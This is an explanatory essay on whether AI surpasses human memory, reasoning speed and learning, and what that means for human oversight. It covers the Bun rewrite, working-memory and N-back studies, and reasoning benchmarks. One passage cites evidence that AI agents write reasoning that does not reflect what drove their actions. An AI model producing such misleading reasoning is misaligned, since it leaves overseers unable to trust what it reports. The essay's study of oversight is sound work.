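# Whether AI can surpass human limits in memory, inference and learning, and what follows for human oversight

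## Which human limits are in question, and what would count as surpassing them?

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, reasons slowly when a problem takes many steps, and learns from the experience of one lifetime. Psychologists have measured these limits since the nineteenth century. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because many plans for using AI safely rely on human oversight, in which people monitor and judge what a system does, and correct or stop it when something goes wrong. The overseers have these limits, while the systems may take in more text, work faster and draw on more experience than any person.

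*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example from May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and works at Anthropic, the AI company that bought it in December 2025. He used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. After 11 days he merged the result into the project's main code, adding 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read slightly more than one line per second without sleeping. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand.

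Sumner read a good deal of the new code next to the old, but he relied mostly on other evidence to approve it. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million individual checks, and he merged only after the whole suite passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He also had separate copies of Claude look only for faults in the changes, and he checked that they caught real discrepancies. Even so, 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got through. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Rust compiler drops a checking statement from the finished product, along with an instruction inside it that the Zig version ran every time. A careful reader could easily have missed this. The count includes only faults that people have noticed, and it comes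 from an employee of the company that makes Claude. The conditions were also unusually good, since few reviewers have an older working version and a million tests to compare against.

Cases like this raise two questions. Can AI systems exceed human limits in memory, inference (drawing conclusions from what one knows) and learning, and if so, do they differ from people in kind or only in speed and scale? What happens to human oversight when people must check, or simply rely on, work beyond their own capacity?

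### How a language model works

Most of the systems in question are large language models, such as Claude, which are programs that produce text. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats for every token of output, and the Bun rewrite took about 690 million output tokens before the merge.

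A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers used in each computation, which developers set by training. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Later stages adjust the weights further, for instance using human ratings of the model's answers or tasks whose results a computer can check. In ordinary use after training, the weights stay fixed. Engineers call this use "inference", which has little to do with the everyday sense of the word, so "running the model" is clearer.

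The text a model can use while it runs consists of its instructions, any documents it is given, and what it has written so far. Its context window is the maximum amount of this text, measured in tokens. The model draws on the text through an operation called attention, which scores earlier tokens for relevance to the token being processed and mixes in information from them in proportion to their scores. A fact can reach the model's output through the weights, if it was in the training data, or through the context window. If a fact came only through the context window, the model loses it when that text is gone, unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

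Two copies of a model can therefore share everything they learned in training and still have different information in their context windows. Sumner gave the copies that looked for faults only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, so that they would not simply accept that copy's justification.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought. The model reads the chain so far as it generates each new token, so the chain can store partial results. People can read it too, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can produce reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions.

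### Three limits on human minds

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that human minds have limited time, computation and communication, and that many traits people associate with intelligence are ways of coping with these limits, which machines do not have to share. He draws on a tradition in cognitive science that explains a mental ability by asking what problem it solves and what an ideal solution would look like, and he applies this method to the mind as a whole.

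People have limited time to learn, so they have limited data to learn from. They could not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, and even a person in no danger has well under a million hours of life in which to learn. A longer life also makes it worth exploring for longer before settling down to use what one knows, because there will be more occasions to use the information. Griffiths traces people's fast learning to these limits. A learner with little data can reach the right conclusion only if its inductive bias favours that conclusion. Inductive bias is the machine-learning term for anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Part of people's inductive bias comes from evolution, which Griffiths compares to training on a larger data set before the individual starts learning.

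The amount of data a machine can learn from depends largely on its builder's budget. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, practised for the equivalent of several human lifetimes. Griffiths also calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute would take over 5,000 years to say the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He counts each token as a word. At three quarters of a word per token, the figure is closer to 3,800 years.

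Limited computation means that each person has one brain and cannot add a second when a problem gets harder. The human answer is to break the problem into parts, set subgoals and reuse solutions that worked before. Griffiths expresses this with a formula from the study of rational metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason. On the classical view, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A metareasoner first has to choose which computation *c* to carry out, and picks the one that maximises

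max over actions *a* of E[*u*(*x*) | *a*, *c*] − cost(*c*)

The first term is the expected utility of the best available action, as estimated by the computation. The second is the time and effort the computation takes. If thinking took neither, an agent would plan all the way to the end. Since it takes people both, they often do better with a shortcut that sometimes fails.

According to Griffiths, computers have found the shortest solution to a Rubik's cube from any scrambled position, never more than 20 moves, but these solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred standard sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. Their method is far shorter to describe than the table and fits in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have called some machine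 moves alien. The program chose those moves for a small expected advantage many turns later, so no subgoal explains them.

The last limit is on communication, since people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces language, teaching and writing to this limit, along with institutions such as companies and scientific journals, which let a group accumulate more than any member could learn alone. He also shows how a population could reason well without any individual doing the full calculation. If each person holds a single hypothesis, and members of the next generation prefer to learn from people whose hypotheses explained the latest evidence well, then over time the distribution of beliefs in the population approximates the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

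Machines can skip much of this, since an engineer can copy weights exactly. Griffiths concludes that AI systems need language and teaching among themselves only if their designers isolate them from one another. The Bun rewrite suggests that present systems are partly isolated, because copies of a model share weights but not context windows. Early in the project, the copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with commands that affected shared files. To get them to cooperate, Sumner introduced written guides, a division of labour and rules about which commands each could use. These measures look a lot like the human devices Griffiths describes.

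He explains how the three limits would plausibly produce these traits, but he doesn't test this experimentally or rule out other causes. He also doesn't claim that machines always escape the limits. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would face all three, and might need human-like solutions. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) also derives fast learning from limited time, and the habit of splitting problems from limited computing power, but it calls for engineers to deliberately build such constraints into AI. It describes current AI as facing virtually no restrictions on data, which is hard to reconcile with its own remark that new data is becoming scarce.

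### What "surpass" can mean

Whether a machine surpasses people depends on which people it is compared with. A program may do better than a typical adult but worse than a specialist. It may also beat every individual specialist but still fall short of a hospital or a scientific field. This last gap matters because institutions exist to get around the limits of single brains. No physicist has seen all the experiments that physics rests on, but the field can use them. Sumner compares one engineer using Claude with a team of three without it, which he estimates would have needed a year. He adds that the team would never have spent that year, so the practical alternative was no rewrite.

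Tools also change the result. Pencil and paper greatly reduce how much a person has to hold in memory, and a computer reduces it further. If a model can search documents and run code while the human participants work from memory, the test measures the effect of the tools as well as the abilities of the model and the participants. The same is true if the people have tools and the model does not.

The range of tasks also matters, because outperforming people at one task, or at a hundred, does not show that a machine can outperform them at all tasks. A table of cube solutions outdoes every human solver but can do nothing else. Griffiths points out that people are self-contained, work in real time and handle a wide variety of tasks, and that engineers can usually build a machine for one task without meeting all of these demands.

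The most contested distinction is between exceeding people in degree and in kind. A system exceeds people in degree if it does what they could do, only faster or in larger amounts, and in kind if no person could do the work, or perhaps even follow it, however long they had. The Bun rewrite is clearly a difference of degree. The alien Go moves are harder to classify because experts may come to understand them with study. Researchers disagree about whether any difference in kind exists.

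For oversight, AI should be compared with the person on duty, given the tools and hours that person has. A tired clinician who has to sign off on a model's findings may miss errors that the world's best radiologist could correct. Some work is easy to check even when it was hard to produce. For example, anyone can confirm a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves.

### What an overseer needs

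*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when risks require it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions the person must meet. The first two are epistemic access, knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when, and causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The other two are self-control, including the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift, and the intention to do the job properly.

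That list does not include time as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions: a person with a few seconds to respond may not understand a warning, and an override button that works for only a split second is useless. With fast systems, it makes sense to count time as a separate need, alongside understanding and the power to change the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents already produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. More time would help those users, but it would help much less with a lookup table that contains no reasons to find.

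The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, asks for all three in practical terms. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes plain-language summaries of a system's reasoning, a maximum workload per shift, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not measure how well these provisions work.

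Experts who advise on an automated decision may lack the power to change it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even if its members had had months to study the method and had understood it perfectly, they could not have changed the grades.

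## How much can a person or a language model hold in mind at once?

To understand a case, an overseer usually has to hold several facts in mind together and relate them to one another. Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps and manipulates information while using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks in tests of short-term memory. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit, such as a familiar word. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller's seven was more of a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that a wide variety of data supported a real limit of three to five chunks.

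Most adults can repeat about seven digits. In the review *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan distinguishes this ability, which varies with the task, from a more constant central store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. People can get past the limit by grouping items. Hardly anyone could repeat the 18 binary digits 110010101011100001 after hearing them once, but someone who has learned to convert each group of three into a single digit has only 6, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 to remember.

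### How far practice stretches the human limit

In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) trained one man for 264 sessions over two years, and the number of digits he could repeat rose from an ordinary 7 on the first day to 82. He heard one digit per second, and each list was a digit longer than the last if he had succeeded and a digit shorter if he had failed. They taught his system for memorizing digits to a second person, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions.

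Both men relied on long-term memory. They tied groups of digits to things they already knew, such as running times for races, and kept the order of the groups in a memorised framework that Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure. With practice, they stored and retrieved the groups faster. Chase and Ericsson concluded that working memory expands with skill, because a practised person can retrieve information from long-term memory directly and quickly.

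The same thing happens with ordinary experts, but only when the material is of a familiar kind. In experiments that Chase and Ericsson review, chess masters could recall almost an entire position after looking at it for 5 to 10 seconds, while novices recalled three or four pieces. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, everyone did poorly. In another experiment, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 lines of a scrambled one. An expert reviewing code can therefore take in far more than four symbols at a time, as long as the code follows patterns the expert has learned. The expert would probably lose much of that advantage if a machine produced correct work with an unfamiliar structure.

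Chunking also helps less when several things have to stay separate because each changes the meaning of the others. Suppose a drug works better in older patients than in younger ones. Its effect depends on age, so drug and age are two interacting variables. If this age difference appears only in women, three variables interact, and if it appears only in women who do not smoke, four do. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions like these, because the task is hard to split into smaller problems. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

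Participants also became less confident as the problems grew more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, so they had some sense that the problems were beyond them. The university warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and then make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way. Many of the situations in which an AI system needs a human overseer involve one of these conditions.

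### What a context window holds

A language model's context window is much larger than any human working memory. OpenAI tests its model GPT-6 Astra on texts of up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that, and would have forgotten most of the wording by the end. The model can still access all the text in its window, because attention can reach every earlier token.

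In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average. Every model, including some far smaller than the leading ones, recalled lists of up to 20 digits without error. Chase and Ericsson's two experts could have done so too, but the people in this study were paid volunteers from an online platform with no special training. The models also came close to perfect scores on the other tasks, such as memorising a map and answering questions about routes after it was removed. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory made little consistent difference to their scores. The scores became more human when Wang and colleagues made the models write what they had read into a store with only four entries and answer from that store alone.

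Even with a perfect record of a text, a model still has to find the right passage and use it correctly. Developers use "needle" tests, which hide target passages in a long text, to check whether a model can find them. In the version of its MRCR test that OpenAI made public in 2025, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about a certain animal. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of those requests, such as the third. With eight needles there are eight such replies, so the model has to find these near-identical passages and tell them apart by their order.

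OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model in September 2026, gives these scores for version 2 of the test with eight needles:

| Length of text (tokens) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% | 91.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | 73.8% |

The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, fell by almost 18 points when the text got longer, even though every passage was in its context window. Astra has nearly closed that gap. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the company reports the best score from any reasoning-effort setting. The task is also easier in one respect than most real reading, because the answer appears word for word in the text. A model could score 100 per cent and still be unable to detect that a clause on page 40 of a contract cancels one on page 900. Halford's participants, by contrast, had the graph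 in front of them, and their difficulty lay entirely in relating its parts.

(Astra can also search earlier context windows and keep notes from one to the next, but that is closer to learning than to working memory.)

### The N-back task

Researchers often use a task called N-back to compare how well models and people use information, not just how well they find it. A participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N positions earlier. In 2-back, if the letters are R, T, K, R, the correct answer for the last R is "no match", because the letter two places before it is T. But R also appeared three places back, and a participant who remembers seeing it but not exactly where may answer "match". Psychologists call such a letter a lure. People's performance drops steeply as N increases, and they wrongly report matches most often on lures.

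Language models make the same kind of mistake, even though they can still read the whole sequence. In 2024 Dongyu Gong and two colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that its performance dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded that its working memory capacity was about three, much like a person's.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, objected that a model might fail because it had misunderstood the task. They ran the same sequences on GPT-3.5 and seven other models, and asked each model to name the letter it was comparing with the current one, to see which rule each answer followed. The weakest models named the right letter at most 22 per cent of the time in 2-back and 3-back.

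To find out why, Hu and Lewis picked one model from each of three performance levels, gave each instructions for 2-back and measured the probability it assigned to continuations that followed the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back rules. Qwen 1.5 14B, one of the weakest, favoured 1-back even after a full worked example, and its own answers fitted 1-back almost perfectly. In a separate trial with immediate corrections, it never got two answers in a row right. Gemma 2 27B, a middling model, favoured the correct rule after an example, but drifted towards 1-back during a long sequence as its mistakes accumulated in the text. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of them, favoured the correct rule from the instructions alone and named the right letter 99 per cent of the time in 2-back and 93 per cent in 3-back.

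If a human participant answered by the 1-back rule throughout, the experimenter would repeat the instructions rather than record a memory span. Hu and Lewis are therefore right that a low score alone is weak evidence about capacity. But they claim only that misunderstanding explains the poor results "at least in part", and their best model, Llama, also did worse as the memory load increased. By 10-back, it named the correct letter 57 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent when Hu and Lewis first showed it examples of every easier level. Its accuracy at answering "identical" or "different" was higher, at 72 and 85 per cent respectively, but two-thirds of the letters were not matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67 per cent.

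### Finding the right letter and misreading it

A later study by Gong, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), addresses much of this objection. It tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given three solved sequences before the test and the correct answers to all earlier letters during it, so its own errors could not affect its later answers. The rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the assigned rule in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and N, all in small models at 4-back or above.

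Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between a participant's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread. A *d′* of zero means guessing. A model that reports 84 per cent of matches and wrongly reports a match on 16 per cent of other letters has a *d′* of about 2. The median across the 15 models was 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. In 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures, which repeated a letter next to the target position, and to 4 per cent of other non-matches.

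Researchers had offered two explanations. According to the precision account, attention is too imprecise to pick out one position, so it also falls on the neighbouring letters. According to the interference account, attention falls on the correct letter, but the content of other letters gets mixed in and corrupts the decision. Both accounts predict errors on lures. They are hard to tell apart in people because an experimenter sees only the answer, but Gong could examine a model's attention directly.

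A model processes text in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads that compute attention separately. Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task and recorded where they attended when a model missed a real match. In 2-back, 3-back and 4-back, these heads failed to attend to the right letter in only 16, 7 and 8 per cent of the misses, respectively. In the rest, they attended to the right letter, and the error arose either in what they passed on or in later layers.

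When the model mistook a lure for a match, its attention had usually gone to the lure. This weakens the interference account less than it seems to, because the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, and on a lure trial it occurred in the wrong place. To avoid the error, the model needs to use information about position, which Gong showed it had computed. In 2-back, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal numbers could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's own answers separated them only slightly better than chance. In the median case, the classifier correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

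Gong then tested changes to the models' processing. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised *d′* by a median of 0.05. Halving the information about which letter stood at each non-target position raised it by a median of 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing a random set of directions of the same size from the model's internal numbers had no effect. Qwen2.5-14B scored higher on 3-back with the competing letters suppressed (3.38) than on 2-back without help (2.42).

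A simplified formula from the paper shows why removing the competition can do so much:

*d′* = (*S* + (1 − *a*)*B*) / √((1 − *a*)²*D* + *Z*)

*S* is the real difference between matches and non-matches, and *a* is the fraction of the competing letters' content that the experimenter removes. *B* is the average amount those letters add to that difference. Lures make *B* negative because they push non-matches towards "match". *D* is the variation in the decision that the competing letters cause, and *Z* is all other noise. As *a* rises, the negative term in the numerator shrinks and so does the denominator, and both changes improve sensitivity. Sharper attention in one head removes only the part of the competition that comes through that head. The formula does not explain why removing all of the competing content worked slightly less well than removing half.

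The intervention works only if the experimenter already knows which letter is the target, so it helps diagnose the problem but is not a fix. Gong also trained very small models from scratch on N-back alone. Models with a single layer of attention got worse as N increased, while suitable models with two layers scored very highly at every N from 1 to 6. The basic design of these models therefore doesn't force the decline, which seems to come from how general training on text taught them to combine information.

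All 15 of Gong's models are small by 2026 standards, some date from 2019, and the study covers only one task, with single letters. Removing interference helped the larger models more, which suggests that the problem does not simply fade with size. But the largest model has only 14 billion parameters, too few to support claims about the leading systems. Wang and colleagues' results count against extending Gong's findings to those systems, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to perfect on memory tasks that included N-back up to 3-back. So was Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than Gong's largest model, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Newer training methods may have helped, or the tests may have differed in how many lures they contained. Nobody appears to have tested a current leading model on Gong's harder levels with lures.

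### Secrets that nobody wrote down

A person playing Hangman picks a word and keeps it in mind while another player guesses letters. The word takes up one chunk of working memory. Language models with very large context windows have failed at this, because a word they haven't written down isn't in the context window.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, starting afresh each time. If a model chooses one number and answers honestly, the probability that it answers "yes" to 4 is the probability that it chose 4, and likewise for the other numbers, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added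 up to less than 0.05, so these models answered "no" almost every time.

Three models came within 0.2 of the correct total of 1, but that doesn't prove they had chosen a number. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 1.085. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, its total was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. If the model had chosen a number, its total would have stayed at 1 for every range.

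In another of their games, the model had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o first contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. A control experiment suggests that this was only partly because the model had no object in mind, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues give. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

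*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical argument for why the missing secret matters. Suppose the board shows C _ T, the word could still be CAT or COT, and the player guesses A. The host must accept the letter if the secret is CAT and reject it if the secret is COT. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so it has the same probability of accepting the letter. It therefore cannot always be right in both cases, even if it chooses at random. The argument assumes that the host might have picked either word. A program that always chose CAT would be consistent, but players would soon learn the word.

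They tested this by stopping games after four turns and copying the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the rest. Four openly available models from 2025 passed 2 to 12 per cent of Hangman games when the software discarded their private reasoning after each turn, and 82 to 98 per cent when it kept the reasoning. For some models, a short private note, usually under 100 tokens, worked as well as keeping the reasoning or better, and the largest model passed every game with one. Commercial-style memory systems that store and search past conversation hardly helped, because the secret had never been in the conversation.

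Notes were less reliable in a more practical task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. One model passed 96 per cent of sessions with a private note, but another never passed more than 20 per cent with any kind of note and often revealed the illness. A student practising with the second model might not notice that the patient's condition had changed halfway through.

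Whether a model can keep a secret therefore depends largely on the software around it. Developers can change that software without retraining the model, and some have started to. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the test's default software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own, which carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next. OpenAI's software also condenses long conversations, which may explain some of the improvement.

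## How fast and how far can each reason?

Working memory limits how many ideas a person can connect at once. How far a line of reasoning gets also depends on how quickly each step follows the last and how many steps the reasoner can take before a mistake spoils the result.

### Human speed

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected estimates of how fast people process information in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They express speed in bits per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. People process about 10 bits per second whether typing, moving or memorising, while their senses take in about a billion.

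A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average. After a *q*, for example, the *u* adds almost nothing. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this sum counts only what changes the outcome. Pressing a key harder leaves the text the same, so it adds no bits. When a skilled solver turns a Rubik's cube, the choice of turn counts, but the extensive, fast and precise processing needed to control the fingers and correct their movements by touch does not. The 10 bits therefore describe how fast people make choices that matter to a task, which is much less than everything the brain does. The brain may also produce plans or thoughts faster than the hands and mouth can express them. The existing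 estimates all come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule this out, and Jiang treats it as an open question.

Other estimates are higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a study of 17 languages in which speech conveyed about 39 bits per second, however fast the speakers talked. Part of the difference arises because the speech study treated each syllable as predictable only from the one before it, while the estimate of one bit per character allows for much more of the context. At one bit per character, a person talking at 150 words a minute would convey about 13 bits per second. The sensory figure is just as uncertain. One estimate in the review puts the retina's output to the brain at about 10 million bits per second, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's total. Xie and Alanwar consider such numbers accurate only to about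 a factor of ten. Still, every estimate for speech or deliberate action is in the tens of bits per second or lower.

### How fast models write

An overseer mostly takes in text, so reading speed is the more useful comparison. Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies, which Xie and Alanwar cite.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, once measured GPT-6 Astra's output at 54 tokens a second. Its later figures are between 45 and 49, depending on the reasoning effort the user sets. At three quarters of a word per token, 45 tokens a second is about 2,000 words a minute, or 8.5 times human reading speed. That would be around 170 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, if the text carries as much information per word as ordinary English.

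OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes a mode in which the new models write up to 4.5 times as fast as standard but use up a customer's allowance sooner. If the standard speed is still about 45 tokens a second, the faster mode can write up to roughly 9,000 words a minute, or 38 times human reading speed.

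The difference in hardware speed is far greater. A neuron can fire at most several hundred times a second, while a typical AI chip runs at one or two billion cycles a second. This ratio of millions does not carry over to reasoning, because each token takes many cycles. At 45 tokens a second, a chip running at two billion cycles a second uses more than 40 million per token. The chips must compute every layer in order, and fetch billions of weights from memory, before the model can start on the next token. They are fast mainly because they do many calculations in parallel. Providers use much of this capacity to serve many customers at once, which slows down the text each customer receives.

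A model may also need many tokens to reach a conclusion. At its highest effort setting, Astra reasons for so long that its answer begins to appear only after 214 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Another measurement puts the wait at 200 seconds, compared with 3 seconds at the lowest setting. In 200 seconds, a model writing at 45 tokens a second produces about 6,750 words, which would take a person 28 minutes to read. Developers can therefore speed up a model's reasoning by having it use fewer tokens, even if it writes no faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the old one on the company's internal test of long professional projects, with 22 per cent fewer output tokens.

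### What written reasoning adds

Each token passes through the model's layers once, and the number of layers is fixed. This limits how many steps the model can take before it produces a token when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then makes a long series of swaps. An observer who follows the swaps one by one only has to remember where the ball is now. A model that has to answer immediately after reading the list of swaps must work out the result in a fixed number of layers, even if the list has thousands of entries. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it can read that position back and work out one swap at a time.

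William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). The transformer is the design behind most language models, which combines layers with attention. They considered an input of *n* tokens and asked what a transformer can compute when the length of its chain of thought grows with *n* at different rates:

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
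| --- | --- |
| None | Not every problem like the cups, nor whether a route connects two points in a network |
| About log *n* tokens (some 20 for a million-token input) | Only slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

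The last class, called P, covers much of practical computing, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map. The limits in the first row depend on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Some of the positive results require small changes to the standard design.

These results show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the chain may be too long to be practical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of *n*³ tokens would be a billion tokens long. Astra would need more than eight months to write it, and it would fill the context window a thousand times over. The theory shows how models can overcome a weakness of answering at once, but not that they can do anything people can't, since a patient person with enough paper can also solve any problem in P by following the steps.

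Astra scores higher when it reasons longer, but with diminishing returns. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests, Astra scored 43 at its lowest effort setting with 10.3 million output tokens, 52 at the medium setting with 18.2 million, and 57 at the highest with 54.3 million. Moving from the medium to the highest setting tripled the number of tokens and added 5 points.

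Running many attempts in parallel is a different way to use more computation. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts is correct. But someone or something then has to identify a correct one. A computer can do this when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. Without such a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which fails if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

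Parallel attempts can't replace a long chain of reasoning when each step depends on the last. If a thousand copies of a model answer the cup question at once and then vote, each copy still has only its fixed number of layers. The vote averages out random slips but adds almost no depth. The 64 copies of Claude in the Bun rewrite were useful because Sumner could divide the code into parts that different copies could translate at the same time.

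### How far the reasoning reaches

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

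The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may therefore have lost points for correct answers. But if Tier 4 had about the same share of errors as the whole set, the early score would have been below 50 per cent even if a correct answer had been marked wrong on every faulty problem.

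Much professional work consists of many different steps over hours or days, unlike a mathematics problem with a single answer. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how much of this kind of work a model can do. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how long the model takes.

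Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates its probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80 per cent success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86.

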